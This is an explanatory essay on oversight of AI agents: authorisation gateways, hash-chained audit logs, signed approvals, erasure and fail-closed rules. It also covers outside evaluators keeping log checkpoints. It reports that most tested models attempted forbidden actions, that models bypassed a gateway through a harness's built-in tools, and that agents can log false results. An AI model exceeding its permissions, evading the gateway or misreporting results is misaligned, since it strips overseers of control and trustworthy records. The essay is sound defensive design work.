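aiAuthZ, which Kodathala published in July 2026, is a gateway that authorises agents' actions. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. The person instructing the agent tags each message with a MAC. The gateway checks the tag, and rejects messages that it has seen before or whose time is more than five minutes out. It then compares the requested action with that person's permissions, adds its decision to a hash chain and answers "allow" or "deny".

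Kodathala tested 15 AI models on eight attack scenarios. Fourteen of the models attempted at least one forbidden action, and the gateway blocked every attempt. Since the rules banned those actions outright, the result mainly confirms that the gateway applies its rules. In a separate test with simulated banking tasks, the rules also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that each of two models completed fell from 100% to 80%.

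A gateway records only what passes through it. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two harnesses switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- a program that scans the harness's settings for tools that overlap with the gateway's;
- a network on which the gateway is the agent's only way out;
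- keeping passwords and other credentials only on the gateway.

Keeping credentials on the gateway suits refunds particularly well. If the agent doesn't have the bank login, its built-in tools can't pay anyone.

### Approvals tied to one action

A manager who types "yes" in a chat window has agreed to something, but the log may not show exactly what. Brömme wants auditors to be able to check whether the details of the executed action match those of the approved one. A hash makes this easy. Before asking for approval, the harness calculates

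d = H(r ‖ refund number ‖ amount ‖ card ‖ expiry time)

where r is a long random value. The manager's device displays the details and signs d. The gateway calculates d again from the order it is about to send, and refuses the order unless it finds a signed approval for that value that nobody has used before. If Lind changes the card after Baran approves a refund, d changes and the gateway refuses the order.

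This would not have protected refund 7731, because Lind changed the card on the refund 25 seconds before Baran approved it. Baran would have needed a screen that also showed the card the customer originally paid with.

All the programs have to write the details in the same format. If the harness writes "£480" and the gateway writes "£480.00", the hashes will differ and the gateway will refuse a genuine refund. Brömme therefore treats a fixed format as a security requirement.

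When an action needs a person's approval, PunkGo, the logging program in Zhang's *Right to History* (February 2026), logs the request and holds the action. After the person approves, PunkGo resubmits the same action and checks the agent's permissions again, because they may have changed. This takes about 3 milliseconds, excluding the person's response time.

Human review takes much longer than the automated steps, and people may start approving requests without reading them if an agent asks too often. PunkGo gives each agent a limited allowance for its actions. When a person rejects an action, PunkGo deducts 20% of what the action would have used. This discourages floods of requests, although Zhang hasn't worked out the best percentage.

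### Erasing private content without breaking the chain

A refund log contains names, card numbers and complaints. If the company deletes an entry to protect a customer's privacy, the hash chain breaks just as it would if a dishonest insider had deleted it.

aiAuthZ avoids this by leaving the encrypted content out of the chain. The chain covers a hash of the content, along with the decision. When the retention period ends, aiAuthZ blanks the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies, and the log still shows what the gateway decided.

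An operator can encrypt each customer's details with a separate key and destroy that key on request. This makes every copy of the details unreadable at once, including write-once copies, which can't be blanked. The chain can cover the encrypted text because that text never changes. Zhang proposes this for PunkGo but has not built it.

The keys have to be truly separate. In Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues derive them all from one master secret:

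K_t = HKDF(master secret, t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, i)

Each event's key is derived from its batch's key using HKDF, a standard key-derivation function. The company can therefore give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But destroying one event's key does not erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that erasure requires destroying or replacing the batch's key material. Even then, anyone with the master secret can recalculate the original batch key. A company that expects many erasure requests would do better to generate a random key for each customer, even though it then has to store all those keys.

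The remaining hashes can also reveal private data. Many card numbers have 16 digits. If someone knows the first six, which identify the bank, and the last four, at most a million possibilities remain, and a computer can hash them all in about a second. The random value r in the approval hash prevents this if the company stores r with the private details and erases them together.

Erasure gives insiders a new way to destroy evidence. Lind could present the removal of refund 7731's details as a privacy request. Someone other than Lind should therefore hold the keys, a second person should confirm each erasure, and nobody should erase anything under dispute. The refund's number, amount and time can usually stay in the log.

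### Measured costs and stated limits

Agent Flight Recorder, from September 2026, has the most detailed entries of the three systems. Each entry has eight parts:

- the action that the model proposed;
- the result of any policy checks;
- any human approval;
- what actually ran;
- its effects;
- the documents and other sources behind it;
- the version of the software;
- any agent that delegated the task.

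The recorder seals events in batches, usually of 100, and publishes a short value for each batch on a blockchain.

Separate fields make an investigation easier. In a simulated incident, searching the text of an ordinary log for a safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching the recorder's fields returned only the relevant entry. The researchers chose the incident and the questions, so real investigations may show a smaller advantage.

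In the tampering tests, the recorder missed changes to the last of 10,000 events when it used only a hash chain, because no later entry contained that event's hash. Sealing the batch made these changes detectable. Detecting a second, conflicting version of the log required the values on the blockchain.

| System | Time per action | Other measurements | Limits stated by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
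| Agent Flight Recorder | Median of 48 microseconds, against 20 for plain logging | 512 bytes per event, against 272; $2.30 to anchor 100,000 events on a cheaper blockchain network | Misses actions that bypass it; can't vouch for entries written after a takeover; can't restore lost content; the operator can delay anchoring |
| aiAuthZ | At most 30 microseconds | Fewer ordinary banking tasks completed | A harness can bypass it; a full rewrite shows only against an outside checkpoint; control of the gateway defeats it; MACs prove nothing to third parties |
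| PunkGo | Median of 0.7 milliseconds to log a read, about 1.3 for other actions | 19 milliseconds to produce a proof from 10,000 entries | No defence against an administrator; logs what the agent reports without checking it; doesn't log refused actions |

All these delays are much shorter than the AI model's response time, which was between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests. However, aiAuthZ's figure is shorter than most drives take to confirm a write, so it probably doesn't include the wait until the record would survive a crash. Shaw's program does include that wait and needed about 17 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, which would still be barely noticeable for refunds.

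PunkGo's limits matter more for oversight than its speed. If an agent runs a command and reports a false result, PunkGo logs the false result. PunkGo also leaves out attempts that exceed an agent's permissions, whereas aiAuthZ logs its refusals. Zhang argues that the action budget discourages repeated attempts and notes that PunkGo could log them as an option. A supervisor should choose that option, because an agent that keeps trying to open forbidden files deserves attention even if it never succeeds.

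Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using secure hardware to prove to outsiders that the gateway is running an unmodified, published program, which could help with actions that bypass the recorder. Like the enclaves in Custos, this hardware would work better against a remote intruder than against the company that owns the machine.

Agent Flight Recorder omits the model's written reasoning. Its developers explain that reasoning varies between providers and versions, may contain private or proprietary information, and may be covered by a contract that forbids customers to log it. Logged reasoning is also an incomplete account of a model's computation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Logged reasoning can still give investigators useful leads, so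 a company that can keep it should, but separately from the record of actions.

### A refund agent with three logs

Suppose the payments company lets an agent issue refunds of up to £500, each with a manager's approval. It keeps three logs under three administrators:

| Log | What it records | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Harness log | What the agent read and each refund it requested | Lind |
| Gateway log | Each order before it goes to the bank, and the bank's reply | Ruiz, in another department |
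| Approval log | Each signed approval and each new signing key | Dale, in the identity team |

The gateway, not the agent, keeps the bank login. Each log records the value d for every refund. A privacy officer holds the keys to customers' details.

Every five minutes, each machine sends a checkpoint to an outside auditor. It also copies its new entries to a locked storage account that the auditor owns, so the company can't remove the copies by closing the account. The auditor's software then does two things:

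1. It rereads that day's entries on the company's machines, recalculates their hashes and compares them with the checkpoints. This is necessary because a logging program normally extends the last hash without rereading older entries, so the next checkpoint would not reveal an edit.
2. It looks for each refund's d in all three logs. A refund in progress may appear in only one or two of them, so the software raises an alert only if the mismatch is still there five minutes later.

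Overnight, the software rereads the older entries and compares the gateway log with the bank's statement. Each morning, the auditor emails every manager a list of the approvals and new keys in their name. Alerts go to the auditor and to the company's head of compliance, who doesn't report to any of the administrators. The software also logs its own checks, as Brömme recommends, so a skipped check leaves a gap in the log.

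Here is how the design handles five kinds of tampering:

| Test | What shows it | How soon | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind edits an entry in the harness log | A hash that doesn't match the checkpoint | Within 5 minutes for that day's entries, overnight for older ones | Who made the edit |
| Lind deletes the harness log's latest entries | Fewer entries than the last checkpoint counted, or a refund with no matching request | Within 5 minutes from the count, 10 from the missing request | What only the harness had recorded since the last copy |
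| A refund goes out that none of the logs contains | The bank's statement | Overnight | Who sent it, if several people share the login |
| The approval log contains an approval that Baran never gave | An invalid signature, or Baran's morning email | At once if the signature is invalid, otherwise when Baran reads the email | Who made it, and whether Baran's denial is true |
| Lind and Ruiz keep a refund out of both their logs | The bank's statement | Overnight | Which of them did what, and any hidden action that moved no money |

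Suppose the agent issues a refund at 10:02 after reading a customer's email, and Lind changes the email in the log at 10:20. The 10:05 checkpoint exposes the change, and the locked copy still has the original email. If Lind instead makes the change at 10:04, before the checkpoint, both the checkpoint and the copy will contain the altered email. The other logs would then reveal a false amount or card number, but not a false email, because only the harness recorded the email.

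If Lind deletes everything after 10:18 at 10:24, the 10:20 checkpoint shows that entries are missing, and the locked copy can restore those from before 10:20. Entries from 10:20 to 10:24 are lost. The gateway log still lists any refunds from those four minutes, but investigators can't find out what the agent read before requesting them. If the agent requested no refunds and only looked up customers' details, the other two logs contain nothing about it. A crash could explain the loss of the last few seconds, but not the loss of entries that the auditor already has.

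If the finance department has a second bank login for emergencies, a refund sent with it bypasses the gateway and won't appear in any of the three logs. The logs will still agree with one another, and only the bank's statement will show the payment. If the bank can notify the auditor of each payment, the auditor could learn of the refund within minutes instead of a day. The bank has no record of refunds given as store credit, so if the company offers those, it needs a second writer other than the bank to record them.

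The gateway rejects an invented approval that lacks a valid signature, so no money moves. But Dale administers the list of managers' keys and could register a false key as Baran's. All three logs and the bank's statement could then agree on a refund that Baran never saw, and detecting it would depend on Baran reading an email.

If Lind and Ruiz colluded, they would control both the request and the payment, but the bank's statement would expose them the next morning. Lind and Dale are a more dangerous pair, even though neither controls payments. A refund requested by Lind's harness and validated against Dale's key list would look normal in every record, including the bank's. The key list therefore needs at least as much protection as the gateway. The company could have an outside certification authority confirm each manager's identity before adding a key. Lind and Dale would then also have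 to deceive or recruit someone at the authority.

The log needs little computing power. If the agent issues 2,000 refunds a day with 20 log entries each, Agent Flight Recorder's measurements suggest about two seconds of processing and 20 megabytes of storage a day, plus whatever emails and documents the company chooses to keep. Approvals take far more time: at 30 seconds each, 2,000 of them would occupy managers for almost 17 hours a day. The company might let a manager sign one approval that covers all refunds under £50 for a day, up to a total of £2,000. This saves most of the work if most refunds are small, but the log no longer shows that a person looked at each one.

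### Whether to stop when logging fails

If the gateway can't save an entry, it can refuse the refund (*failing closed*) or send it without a record (*failing open*). Shaw's program fails closed, and so does the Open Agent Passport, a similar authorisation system that Kodathala describes. Agent Flight Recorder lets actions continue if its blockchain is unavailable, but still records them locally.

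The argument for stopping the system when logging fails is that an insider could otherwise break the log and act without leaving a record. Insiders would then have a reason to cause logging failures when they most wanted to avoid leaving evidence. If the system stops, an insider who breaks the log gains only a delay.

If a system fails closed, meaning it stops acting when it can't write to its log, anyone who can fill up the disk can halt the business. After a few such outages, managers may order staff to turn off the logging requirement, and it may stay off for much longer than any outage would have lasted. Stopping may only delay a customer's refund by an afternoon, but it can be dangerous when the agent controls a hospital's ventilation. For such a system, failing closed has to mean handing control to a person or switching to a safe fixed setting.

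The right choice depends on which record is missing, how urgent the action is and how easily someone could reverse it. The refund agent could follow these rules:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The gateway can't save its entry | Send no refunds |
| The harness log or approval log is down | Finish refunds that already have a request and an approval on record, but start no new ones |
| The auditor is unreachable | Continue for up to 30 minutes or £5,000 in refunds, whichever comes first, then stop |

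The £5,000 limit caps how much money can leave while the company could still rewrite the record of it. Lind could extend this tamper window from five minutes to 30 by deliberately cutting the connection to the auditor, but the auditor would notice the missing checkpoint after five minutes, and the bank's statement would still arrive overnight.

### Outside evaluators as holders of records

A developer that oversees its own models has no bank to keep a second record, but outside evaluators could hold its log checkpoints. Two leading developers now have evaluators working on site. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, have "employee-like access" to the company. Сизов reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own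 risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose how far they depended on redacted evidence.

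OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, including during internal use. Transluce's six-week project reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

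OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. The programme appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

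It is unclear how far either arrangement covers logs. Apollo Research almost certainly needs some record of what models do inside OpenAI to study it, and METR's access to internal tools may well include logs of agents' actions. But none of the terms described here provide for sending checkpoints outside either company.

An evaluator who reads a log on a company laptop sees whatever the company's systems display, and can't tell if the company changed an entry before the reading or changes one afterward. If METR kept a checkpoint on its own computers, it could return a year later and confirm that the log still contained everything it had read. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests important alongside access. A checkpoint would help with those too,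 because a second team can repeat an analysis only if it has the same data.

Confidentiality is a weak reason for a developer to refuse to share checkpoints with an evaluator, because neither the hash nor the count of entries in a checkpoint would help a competitor build a better model. The count might show how heavily the developer uses its own agents, but the developer could hide this by adding empty entries. Full copies of the logs, however, could contain valuable secrets and would make the evaluator a target for thieves. An encrypted copy in locked storage controlled by a third party would be safer.

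Checkpoints could also make redactions easier to trust. METR could publish a hash of its unredacted report combined with a long random value. If a court or regulator later obtained the full report, it could confirm that the text matched what METR had written in November 2026.

The holder also has to keep collecting checkpoints for as long as the model is in use. Transluce's six weeks on site would be long enough to start but would not cover a year of use, so the developer would have to keep sending checkpoints after the team left. The holder should also be independent of the developer. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

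Evaluators on site can also run harmless test tasks and check whether the developer's logs miss any of the actions, much as Korman and Knowles did with Microsoft's logs. They should choose the tasks and times themselves, without telling the people who run the log.
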